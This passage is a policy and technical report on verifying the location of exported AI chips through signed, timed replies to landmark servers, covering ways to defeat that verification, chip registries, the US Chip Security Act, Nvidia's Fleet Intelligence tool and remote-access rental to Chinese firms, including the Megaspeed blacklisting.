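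Uncertainty about the signing time also widens the circle. Suppose a chip takes between 1 and 3 milliseconds to sign. The verifier can safely subtract only 1 millisecond from the round-trip time, so when the chip takes 3, the other 2 add 200 to 300 km to the circle's radius. If the verifier subtracted the average of 2 milliseconds instead, a chip that signed in 1 could be 100 to 150 km farther away than the calculation allowed. Subtracting nothing is always safe, and the verifier should do that for the server's main processor, which relays the messages, because the owner controls it and could replace it with a faster one.

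A cryptographic technique called distance bounding keeps signing out of the timed part. The chip prepares secret values beforehand, answers the challenge with an operation that takes almost no time, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. AI chips would need firmware that supports this, and the protected part of the chip would have to produce the quick answer.

### Johor and Hanoi

Suppose a chip in Johor, Malaysia, answers a landmark server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds. Even if the verifier subtracts nothing for signing time, the chip must be within 300 km of the server by fibre, or 450 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest part of China likely to have a data centre is the island of Hainan, about 1,970 km from Singapore. A round trip there would take about 13 milliseconds even in a vacuum, so the 3-millisecond reply rules out China.

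The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor. The circle also contains Singapore, part of Sumatra and much of peninsular Malaysia.

Hanoi is harder because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. If the landmark server is also in Hanoi, a signal needs at least 1.4 milliseconds to reach the border and return by fibre, but only 0.93 milliseconds in a vacuum. A 1-millisecond reply puts the chip within 100 km at fibre speed, which rules out China, but within 150 km at the more cautious vacuum speed, which does not. To be sure the chip is not in China, the verifier needs a round-trip travel time of about 0.9 milliseconds or less. Half a millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time would add 50 to 75 km of uncertainty about the chip's distance, which is a large share of the 140 km to the border.

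A distant landmark server cannot show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, however good the network. Ho Chi Minh City, for example, is about 1,140 km from Hanoi but less than 900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. Any circle around Ho Chi Minh City large enough to include Hanoi therefore also includes part of China.

The check can succeed only if the circle's radius is smaller than the distance from the landmark server to the nearest restricted place. IAPS therefore suggests that several landmark servers would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each major city or subregion might need its own.

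### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A chip's owner can delay the reply to a challenge, but cannot answer a challenge before it arrives. The owner can therefore make the chip look farther away than it is, but no nearer than the speed of light allows. A quick reply proves that the chip is close, while a slow one is compatible with almost any location.

Networks also produce long delays without any tampering. IAPS found an average round-trip time of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. It also describes how a packet from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart, could travel 11,050 km by going through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again.

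The check therefore either shows that the chip is outside China or leaves its location undetermined, because no reply time can show that a chip is in China.

An owner who adds a lot of delay will attract attention because, as AI Frontiers points out, the circle of possible locations might cover the whole globe. Small delays near a border are harder to notice. A chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, could sit about 100 km away in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and a few extra milliseconds would look like ordinary congestion. The remedy is a fixed time limit. Slower replies never count as proof, so the owner gains nothing by adding delay, but an honest owner with a slow connection will also fail.

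The asymmetry protects a verifier only if they treat delay as an upper limit on distance. If they instead use each delay to estimate the actual distance, the owner can shift the estimated position by slowing the replies to some landmark servers more than others. IAPS cites 2010 research in which attackers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

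Congestion can only add time, so the verifier should send several challenges (the later IAPS proposal suggests about 20) and keep the fastest reply. One fast, properly signed reply is enough to show that the chip was nearby at that moment. One slow reply should not start an investigation, and the IAPS proposal would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. A lasting change may also justify an inquiry. If a chip has answered in 3 milliseconds for a year and now takes 40, someone may have moved it, or its internet provider may have changed a route.

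### "Not in China" and "in this building"

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this kind of tracking would locate chips at the country level. That is often enough to show that a chip has not gone to China, but not enough to identify the building it is in.

The round-trip times by fibre to two data centres 1 km apart differ by at most 10 microseconds. The verifier could tell them apart only if it knew the signing time and the delay in every piece of network equipment to within a few microseconds. IAPS suggests that a dense network of landmark servers might eventually allow checks at the level of a data centre. For now, sending an inspector is a much better way to find out whether a server has moved to another building in the same city.

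### Combining and calibrating landmark servers

Each reply to a landmark server places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers servers in Singapore and Penang in 4 milliseconds each. At the speed signals travel in fibre, it must be within 400 km of both cities. The cities are about 590 km apart, so the circles overlap in a lens roughly 200 km wide and 540 km long, stretching from Sumatra to the sea off Malaysia's east coast.

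If a third server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of that city, and the other two circles add almost no information. A single nearby server can narrow down the chip's location more than many distant ones. Distant servers matter mainly where no server is close, or where the verifier worries that the closest one is reporting false measurements.

The circles so far are drawn as if the signal travelled in a straight line at full speed. Real routes bend and pass through equipment, so a chip is usually much nearer than the edge of its circle. Calibration uses measurements of real networks to draw smaller circles. In the later IAPS proposal, landmark servers time messages to each other across known distances and fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of the observed distances below it. They repeat this regularly because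 networks change.

Suppose the physical limit for a certain delay is 900 km, but 95 per cent of the pairs of servers with that delay are less than 500 km apart. The calibrated circle then has a radius of 500 km and may exclude a border that the 900 km circle reached.

But about one pair in twenty is farther apart than the curve allows. If such errors were independent, with ten landmark servers there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one circle left out the chip's true location. The software therefore has to tolerate some circles that are inconsistent with the rest. A verifier should also say which kind of circle it used, because a circle based on the speed of light is a physical limit, while a calibrated circle that excludes China is only statistical evidence.

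The later IAPS proposal cites encouraging results for calibrated systems. Research from 2022 achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmark servers, and a 2024 study achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Such figures usually describe the median error, so half of the estimates are worse, and an enforcer cares most about the worst ones near a border.

### Japan and China

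Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with two hypothetical chips and real ping times between data centres. They assume the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. In the first case, a Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo. The average round trip to Osaka takes 9.33 milliseconds, or 4.665 milliseconds each way, so at fibre speed the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. Brass and Aarne conclude that it is implausible for the chip to be in China.

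In the second case, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese firm, which installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 km. The verifier cannot rule out that the chip is in China and should investigate further.

Ordinary networks inflate the circles drawn from ping times. Osaka is about 400 km from Tokyo and 1,360 km from Shanghai, so the two radii are 2.3 and 3.6 times the actual distances.

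The first result also excludes China only narrowly. The Chinese territory nearest to Osaka, a corner of Jilin province beside North Korea and Russia, is about 960 km away, less than 30 km outside the circle. If the radius were calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, it would be about 1,400 km, and the same reply would not exclude China.

A landmark server in Tokyo, which Brass and Aarne left out for the exercise, would largely solve this. If the chip answered it in 2 milliseconds, even the cautious circle would have a radius of only 300 km, and China is more than 1,000 km from Tokyo. The case study is best read as an argument for putting servers in the cities where the chips are. Its ping times come from ordinary servers, so they don't include the time a chip would need to sign its reply.

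### Tests on real chips

Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful demonstration on that chip. This suggests that the H100's identity features can support a timed check without new hardware. But neither account gives the prototype's accuracy, its signing time or the results of any attempt to deceive it, so the prototype is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a smuggler.

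In more detailed field tests in 2026, Alpay and Alpay placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. Their earlier attempt, on a machine supposedly in Sofia, went much worse. They tried 48 measuring points with known positions and got times from 30, but the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That circle excluded nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

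For the B200, a nearby measuring device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km by fibre, or about 119 km at the cautious figure. Either circle would exclude China in the Hanoi case if the device were in the city itself. In a third test, 167 devices placed an older Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site. The nearest useful device was farther away, and its circle had a radius of 298 km, which is too large to exclude China for a chip in Hanoi. The radii differed because of where the devices were, since both tests used almost the same number of them.

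These tests located the machine that answered on the network, but they did not time a signed reply from the GPU inside it. Alpay and Alpay recorded the GPU's fingerprint separately and joined the two records with a hash. The hash can reveal whether someone later altered the record, but it does not prove that the machine that answered contained that GPU. The measured times also exclude signing, so a signed check at the same sites would probably produce larger circles.

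PC Guide reports that Nvidia's own delay-based service estimates location about as accurately as an IP address lookup. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, says that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool collects network delay and other measurements, signs them with the chip's certificate and sends them to Nvidia.

For the delay measurement to be trustworthy, Nvidia's servers would have to make it themselves, using a fresh challenge that the chip signs. If software on the owner's server measured the delay instead, a dishonest owner could change the number before the chip signed it.

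### Faster links than the calibration assumes

Calibration assumes that the owner's connection is no better than the ones the landmark servers measured. A private fibre line can break this assumption because its signals avoid congestion and detours. For example, if public routes in the area are slow, the calibration might place a chip with a 5-millisecond round trip within 250 km. On a straight private line, a signal could reach a chip 500 km away and return in the same time.

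A well-funded smuggler with many chips near a border could easily afford such a line. IAPS roughly estimates that a private fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Even the top of this range is less than half the price of one H100 server, which was about $280,000 in the Los Angeles smuggling case.

Where the answer matters most, the verifier should rely on physical limits instead of calibration. A private fibre can carry signals faster than the calibrated curve predicts, but not faster than light travels in glass, and no link can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum. For the chip in Johor, the physical limit is enough to exclude China, whatever network the owner uses. Near Hanoi, the verifier needs a landmark server close enough for the physical limit to exclude China.

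Where that isn't possible, the verifier can check the route the traffic took. Internet providers may be able to confirm whether a reply took the route its timing implies. O'Gara and colleagues treat such checks as useful additional evidence for chips near restricted borders, but not as sufficient on their own. The checks depend on providers cooperating, so they are weaker evidence than a short reply time.

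### A landmark server that lies

IAPS cites a 2021 study in which attackers who manipulated a third of the landmark servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. The risk is greater when a verifier relies on a single nearby server, because one false report could then clear a smuggled chip.

If verifiers believe that at most *k* servers are dishonest, they can guard against this by clearing a chip only when at least *k* + 1 servers have each independently excluded China, because at least one of those servers must then be honest. With *k* = 1, the chip in Johor would need to reply quickly to servers in both Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, preferably run by different operators.

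This is easy in Johor, because both servers are far from China. In Hanoi, the verifier would need at least two independent servers in or very near the city, and Chinese agents could reach these more easily than servers in Singapore. IAPS therefore proposes locking the servers in cages and limiting the software they can run. Its later proposal would also have each server prove remotely that nobody had altered its measuring software.

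### A reply from something other than the chip

The timing locates whatever device produced the reply, which may be the server's main processor instead of the GPU. In the later IAPS design, that processor may relay messages signed by the GPU but must not be able to create them.

Every timed reply must depend on both a new challenge and the chip's secret key. If the chip proved its identity only once and the landmark server then timed ordinary pings, the main processor could answer them without involving the chip. A server in Kuala Lumpur could then pass the test while the chip was in Shenzhen.

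With that requirement, forwarding the challenge no longer helps. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so sending the challenge there and returning the signed answer would add at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A copied key would still defeat the check, which the fingerprints proposed by Tee and Happel are meant to prevent.

Even honest forwarding matters near a border, because a relay 50 km away adds only a third to half a millisecond. Some newer products limit the distance between the main processor and the GPU by putting them in one unit. For separate components, the verifier has to time the whole path to the GPU and count any unexplained delay as distance.

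## Running location checks on all exported chips

A timed, signed reply can show that one chip was outside China at one moment. To find out whether any of a million exported chips has gone missing, an enforcer has to know which chips should respond, challenge all of them regularly and deal with any that fail. The United States does not yet run such a programme, but Congress is close to requiring at least part of one.

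### The procedure

1. **Register each chip.** A chip registry is a list that ties each chip's identity to its owner and authorised site. IAPS suggests recording a unique identifier, the buyer and the site or country of use. The registry should also hold the chip's public key, so that a verifier can check its signature. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS keep the registry.
2. **Install the software.** The manufacturer writes a firmware update that lets the chip answer timed challenges. It can install the update on new chips at the factory, but owners have to install it on chips they already have.
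3. **Set how often each chip must answer.** BIS sets the interval, and the owner makes sure that the chip can reach a landmark server.
4. **Define a failure.** A chip fails if it does not answer, if its signature is invalid, or if none of its replies is fast enough to rule out a restricted country.
5. **Investigate.** Staff ask the owner for an explanation, then move on to a video walkthrough, a return request or a site visit if they are not satisfied.
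6. **Act.** BIS can hold back further licences, fine the owner or blacklist it, and refer serious cases to prosecutors.

The interval between checks affects how long a diversion stays hidden and how many false alarms the enforcer gets. If a chip has to answer only once a month, a smuggler who moves it the day after a check has almost a month before anyone notices. A chip that hasn't been diverted might also miss its only challenge that month because it was offline for an hour. If the enforcer challenged each chip daily and declared a failure only after several misses in a row, short faults would rarely cause an alarm.

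The registry is hard to keep up to date, because each seller between Nvidia and the data centre knows only its own customer. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. That entity could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise, each seller could truthfully say that it was no longer responsible for the chips it had sold.

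### Who should run the servers

Only the manufacturer can do some of this work, because it puts the keys in the chips and signs their firmware. Avellar and Grunewald propose that manufacturers also set up the landmark servers. This is convenient but creates a conflict of interest. If Nvidia reports a large customer for diversion, it loses that customer's next order and draws attention to its own sales checks.

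Nvidia could protect itself without falsifying anything by allowing long grace periods, accepting weak excuses when chips don't respond, or letting the sales staff who deal with a customer follow up on its failed checks. CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. That company might still be lenient with Nvidia if Nvidia chose and paid it, so BIS should at least receive the raw timings and the full list of failures.

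### Chips that cannot answer and chips that stay silent

A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based checks therefore cannot detect a diversion between export and installation. This gap is serious because the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went on to China without the buyer ever using them.

A deadline for the first answer would partly close the gap. Suppose a server leaves Taiwan on 1 March and has to answer a location check from Malaysia by 30 April. If someone sends it to Shenzhen in March, the enforcer will notice the missed deadline in May. The smuggler still has two months to resell the server and close the front company, and the enforcer does not know where the server went.

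Chips in storage don't respond to location checks, even when their owners have done nothing wrong. The H200s in storage in Hong Kong, for example, would all miss their checks. Owners would need a way to register chips as stored, and inspectors would have to count some of those chips. Without such counts, a smuggler could list chips as stored after sending them to China.

A diverted chip that is switched on may also not respond if its user blocks the challenges. IAPS therefore treats a chip as suspicious if it never reports its location or stops doing so. A failure to respond has to count as evidence of diversion, but it isn't proof, because chips that haven't been diverted also stop responding.

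### An invented example with one million chips

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the registry lists one million chips and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, have been diverted. In a given month, 90 per cent of the diverted chips do not respond to location checks. Of the 990,000 chips that have not been diverted, 3 per cent also do not respond, because of repairs, storage and network faults.

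diverted and silent: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

honest and silent: 990,000 × 0.03 = 29,700

share of silent chips that are diverted: 9,000 ÷ 38,700 ≈ 23 per cent

More than three quarters of the alarms are false because there are 99 honest chips for every diverted one, even though a diverted chip is 30 times as likely to be silent. The list of silent chips is still useful to inspectors. A chip picked from it has a 23 per cent chance of being diverted, compared with 1 per cent for a chip picked at random from the registry.

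The enforcer can improve these odds by waiting another month. If honest chips failed independently from month to month, only 3 per cent of the 29,700 silent honest chips, or 891, would be silent again. If the 9,000 silent diverted chips all stayed silent, about 91 per cent of the chips silent in both months would be diverted.

That figure is too optimistic, because a chip that is broken, in storage or behind a strict firewall this month will probably be silent next month too. If half of the silent honest chips have lasting problems like these, about 15,100 honest chips will be silent in both months, and diverted chips will make up only 37 per cent of all the chips silent in both. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the chips with short faults have already responded. To raise the diverted share much above 38 per cent, the enforcer has to find out which chips are silent for legitimate reasons.

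Grouping chips by buyer also makes diversion easier to detect. Suppose every buyer has 500 chips and 20 front companies hold all the diverted ones, so that each front company has about 450 silent chips. If undiverted chips failed independently of each other, an honest buyer would have about 15 silent chips and almost never more than 30, so the front companies would be easy to identify.

But chips in the same building share a power supply, a firewall and administrators, so one fault can silence all of them. Suppose 20 of the 1,980 honest buyers are offline for the whole month, which accounts for 10,000 of the silent chips owned by honest buyers. The enforcer then finds 40 buyers with more than half of their chips silent, and 20 of those buyers are front companies.

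| Chips the enforcer investigates (invented numbers) | Diverted | Honest | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips silent this month | 9,000 | 29,700 | 23% |
| Chips silent for two months, if honest failures are independent | 9,000 | 891 | 91% |
| Chips silent for two months, if half of honest silence is lasting | 9,000 | about 15,100 | 37% |
| Silent chips of buyers with more than half of their chips silent | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |

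Grouping also makes follow-up more practical, because the enforcer has to contact 40 buyers instead of asking about 38,700 chips. An honest buyer can support its explanation of an outage with records from its internet provider. If outages are short and affect different buyers at random each month, there is less than a one in five chance that any honest buyer will be on the list two months in a row.

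A smuggler could avoid standing out by diverting only a few of a real company's chips. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips and sends 200 of them to China. About 474 of its chips would not respond to location checks, or 4.7 per cent instead of the usual 3. If legitimately located chips missed checks independently of one another, chance would almost never produce such a large difference. But if honest companies' rates range from 1 to 6 per cent because their networks differ, 4.7 per cent is within the normal range. The enforcer would do better to compare the company's rate with its past rates and check whether the same chips fail to respond every month.

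### What the checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They cite IAPS's 2024 report, but its summary gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. Neither estimate is precise, but both are small compared with the value of the chips. Even $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip if the system covers one million chips. CNAS estimates that checking a returned chip would cost about $2,400 in the larger of the programmes it costed.

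Following up on failed checks could cost more than the servers. If every chip that did not respond in the invented example led to a separate $100 enquiry each month, the total would be about $46 million a year. This is another reason to group chips by buyer and to reduce failures by chips that have not been diverted.

A CSET study concludes that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three researchers, about how they compared delay-based checks with physical inspections. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario.

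Covering realistic assumptions, especially about how smugglers would respond, matters more than the number of scenarios. A result that holds in every scenario at least does not depend on one favorable choice of numbers, but it does not mean that BIS can do without inspectors. CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and it recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads. It also warns that the checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

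### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer. According to CSIS, the original bill covered products under codes 3A090 and 4A090 and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House version unanimously in March 2026.

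*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central passages of the committee's text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether a product has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, and it must use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

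As worded, the requirement seems to apply only to chips shipped or transferred after it takes effect. A server already in a Malaysian data centre might not need a mechanism until its owner sold or moved it.

The bill allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, so it does not require delay-based checks. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that sworn statements from companies would also be acceptable. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, reads the bill as letting the Commerce Department choose one of about four options.

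The Act's value therefore depends heavily on that choice. A sworn statement relies on the owner's word, which trustless verification is meant to replace. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. The staging before the scheduled Super Micro inspection supports her objection.

Researchers disagree about which methods are good enough. CSET would let companies choose at first, then have BIS decide after a test period whether to mandate particular methods. But it would accept only methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks currently qualify. CSET found mail-in inspections too insecure, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective. CSET's caution seems justified for countries near China, because a courier could bring a diverted chip back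 before the deadline. CSET also rejects inventory management tools as insecure, although the Act may allow them.

The Act is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers on the Act and two related bills without endorsing them. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker whose approval was still needed to attach all three to the final package, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bills had changed little. Eastland writes that the Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

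Congress has not yet released or passed the final package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the Act becomes law this month and keeps the committee's deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### What Fleet Intelligence can prove

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could already do part of the work of checking chips' locations. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional service for customers who wanted to monitor the health of their chips. It is free and has been generally available since May 2026.

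CBS News reports that the requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November applies to some foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. Nvidia gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid, and disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

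The tool provides its strongest evidence about a chip's identity. Nvidia says its attestation service checks signed measurements from Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips daily or on demand. Even an owner who controls the server cannot forge these measurements without the chip's key.

The evidence for location is much weaker. Nvidia's dashboard groups servers by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them. If the customer supplies that location, they could enrol a server in Shenzhen as part of a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and its signatures would still be valid. The customer could also alter the tool's program on the server, or route its traffic through Malaysia.

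Signed replies timed by Nvidia's own servers would be better evidence, even if the owner controls the host. An Nvidia official said in 2025 that the company would use communication delays this way, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, but Nvidia's technical description of May 2026 does not mention measuring them.

The tool also covers only the chips an owner enrols. A company that bought 1,000 chips and diverted 100 could enrol the other 900, and all of them would pass. An auditor would notice the missing chips only by comparing the enrolled chips with sales records, which is the purpose of a registry. Front companies that do not present themselves as neoclouds may avoid the requirement entirely.

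The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which shows that the software works on a large scale, but not how many of those chips are abroad. Lambda, an American cloud company, was an early user.

Licensing could encourage more buyers to accept such checks. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed screening, but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. BIS could make regular answers to the checks a condition of a licence.

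### Whether the checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the safeguards. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

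Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only source for these conversations, so his account is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. The company demonstrated a location feature privately in 2025 and now says that Fleet Intelligence can verify location for government audits. These steps are hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for checking which country a newer chip is in.

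The association has a stronger point when it calls the requirements untested. Nobody has published a trial in which thousands of chips signed timed replies while some owners tried to cheat. How often compliant owners' chips fail to reply is also unknown, and that rate largely determines how many false alarms an enforcer would face. A pilot with a few large cloud companies could measure it within months, and CSET's proposed test period would be a good time to run one.

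Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure, intensive verification and reliable international cooperation. The cost estimates for landmark servers suggest that the article overstates the infrastructure needed to check which country a chip is in. International cooperation is a more serious problem, since BIS needs it to keep the registry current and to visit sites abroad. The article also points out that a chip in Singapore might be running workloads for an intermediary with ties to China, which no location check can detect.

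### Disabling chips and requiring operating licences

Even a perfect location check would not stop a diverted chip from working. Infobae reports that the Chip Security Act would let the government locate chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

Each chip could be given a signed licence that expires after, say, 90 days. A server would renew the licence only after receiving a fast, properly signed reply from a permitted location. A chip in Shenzhen would stop working when its last licence ran out. Its user could no longer evade the check by blocking the challenges, and would have to break the chip's own protections.

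IAPS discusses a similar idea called region locking, which already prevents some printers from accepting cartridges sold in another region. A chip could shut down if nobody could verify its location. A milder version would slow its links to other chips until the owner provided an explanation. This would make the chip less useful for training large models but might still let it run smaller jobs.

False alarms would do much more harm under such a system. In the invented example, shutting down every chip that did not respond for a month would stop 29,700 legitimately held chips along with 9,000 diverted ones. A 90-day licence would prevent most shutdowns from short faults, but data centres without an internet connection would need another way to renew it. A technical failure or break-in at the licensing body could also shut down compliant data centres in many countries at once.

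An operating licence that shuts a chip down after a missed location check would be hard to distinguish from a kill switch, which would give foreign buyers who already suspect American chips of containing backdoors a stronger reason to look elsewhere. It would be safer to measure how often chips that have not been diverted miss checks before letting a missed check shut any chip down. Licensing would also do little about chips already in China, because their users could refuse any update that introduced it.

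## When the chip stays in place and the user is abroad

A company that rents out computing power keeps the chips in its own data centre and lets customers use them over a network. A customer reserves servers, logs in over an encrypted connection, uploads programs and data to run on the chips, and downloads the result, such as the weights of a newly trained model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this remote access, though the November 2026 rule does not define the term. A customer might rent eight chips for an afternoon or a whole building for several years.

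Distance is only a minor inconvenience to a remote user. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Johor, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 38 milliseconds. During training, the chips exchange results inside the data centre at every step, so they avoid this delay, which would otherwise badly slow the run.

Suppose BIS checks one of the chips in Johor while the customer in Shanghai is using it. The landmark server in Singapore again gets its signed reply in 3 milliseconds, which correctly rules out the chip being in China. The check doesn't involve the customer's connection, so more landmark servers or a better-protected key would not change the result.

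The location check was designed to find chips that had moved, and it provides no evidence about who receives a chip's computing power. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that under the new rule, an operator also has to consider who that recipient is.

### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* models the AI computing power available to Chinese companies and estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of it as of November 2026. The rented share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of the computing power that could be used to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

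In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that more than a third of the total was rented. The lower figure comes from a new model, so it does not show that Chinese companies are renting less. A change of that size within seven months mainly shows how uncertain such estimates are. It is also hard to say whether renting exceeds smuggling, because Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents comes from a different model and stops at the end of 2025.

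The models that Chinese companies release provide another kind of evidence. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese labs used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The US government has never allowed sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the labs must have rented or smuggled them, but the analysis doesn't show which.

Renting was already common before these estimates. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google's cloud businesses. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These were interview remarks with no published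 method, but they fit the trade pattern described in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

Renting had clear advantages over smuggling. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would add $140,000 to $280,000 to the price of a $280,000 H100 server. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a year's use of the server's eight chips would cost about $140,000, so the smuggling premium alone would cover one to two years of renting. The renter also gets working machines that the operator maintains.

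Renting also carried less legal risk. A smuggler's brokers could go to prison, whereas renting appeared to be lawful. But a renter depends on the operator and on the law not changing. The US government can put pressure on a data-centre operator in Johor that wants to buy more American chips, but it can't switch off a server that has reached Shenzhen.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, shows why investigators need to distinguish renting out chips from smuggling them. American officials suspect the company of diverting chips to China. But a cloud company can also serve Chinese customers from chips that never leave South-East Asia. The two activities can look much alike from outside, because in both cases a firm with no large market at home buys many servers and Chinese companies benefit.

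The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia added the company to its internal "no sell" list the following month. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Prosecutors have not announced charges.

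On 23 November 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The department also listed Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). A Commerce official said all six had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send any of the seven companies goods covered by the export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

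Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Nvidia, which calls diversion in general "negligible", responded to the affair by pointing to its new committee on export controls and national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was not satisfied and publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Senator Pete Ricketts asked why the Commerce Department had taken so long.

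The effect of the listing is also in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that the department did not apply Footnote 4, a designation that extends the blacklist to more foreign-made goods. He thinks the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that the Foreign Direct Product Rule already covers advanced AI chips. That seems the better reading, and it would mean the missing designation matters mainly for weaker chips.

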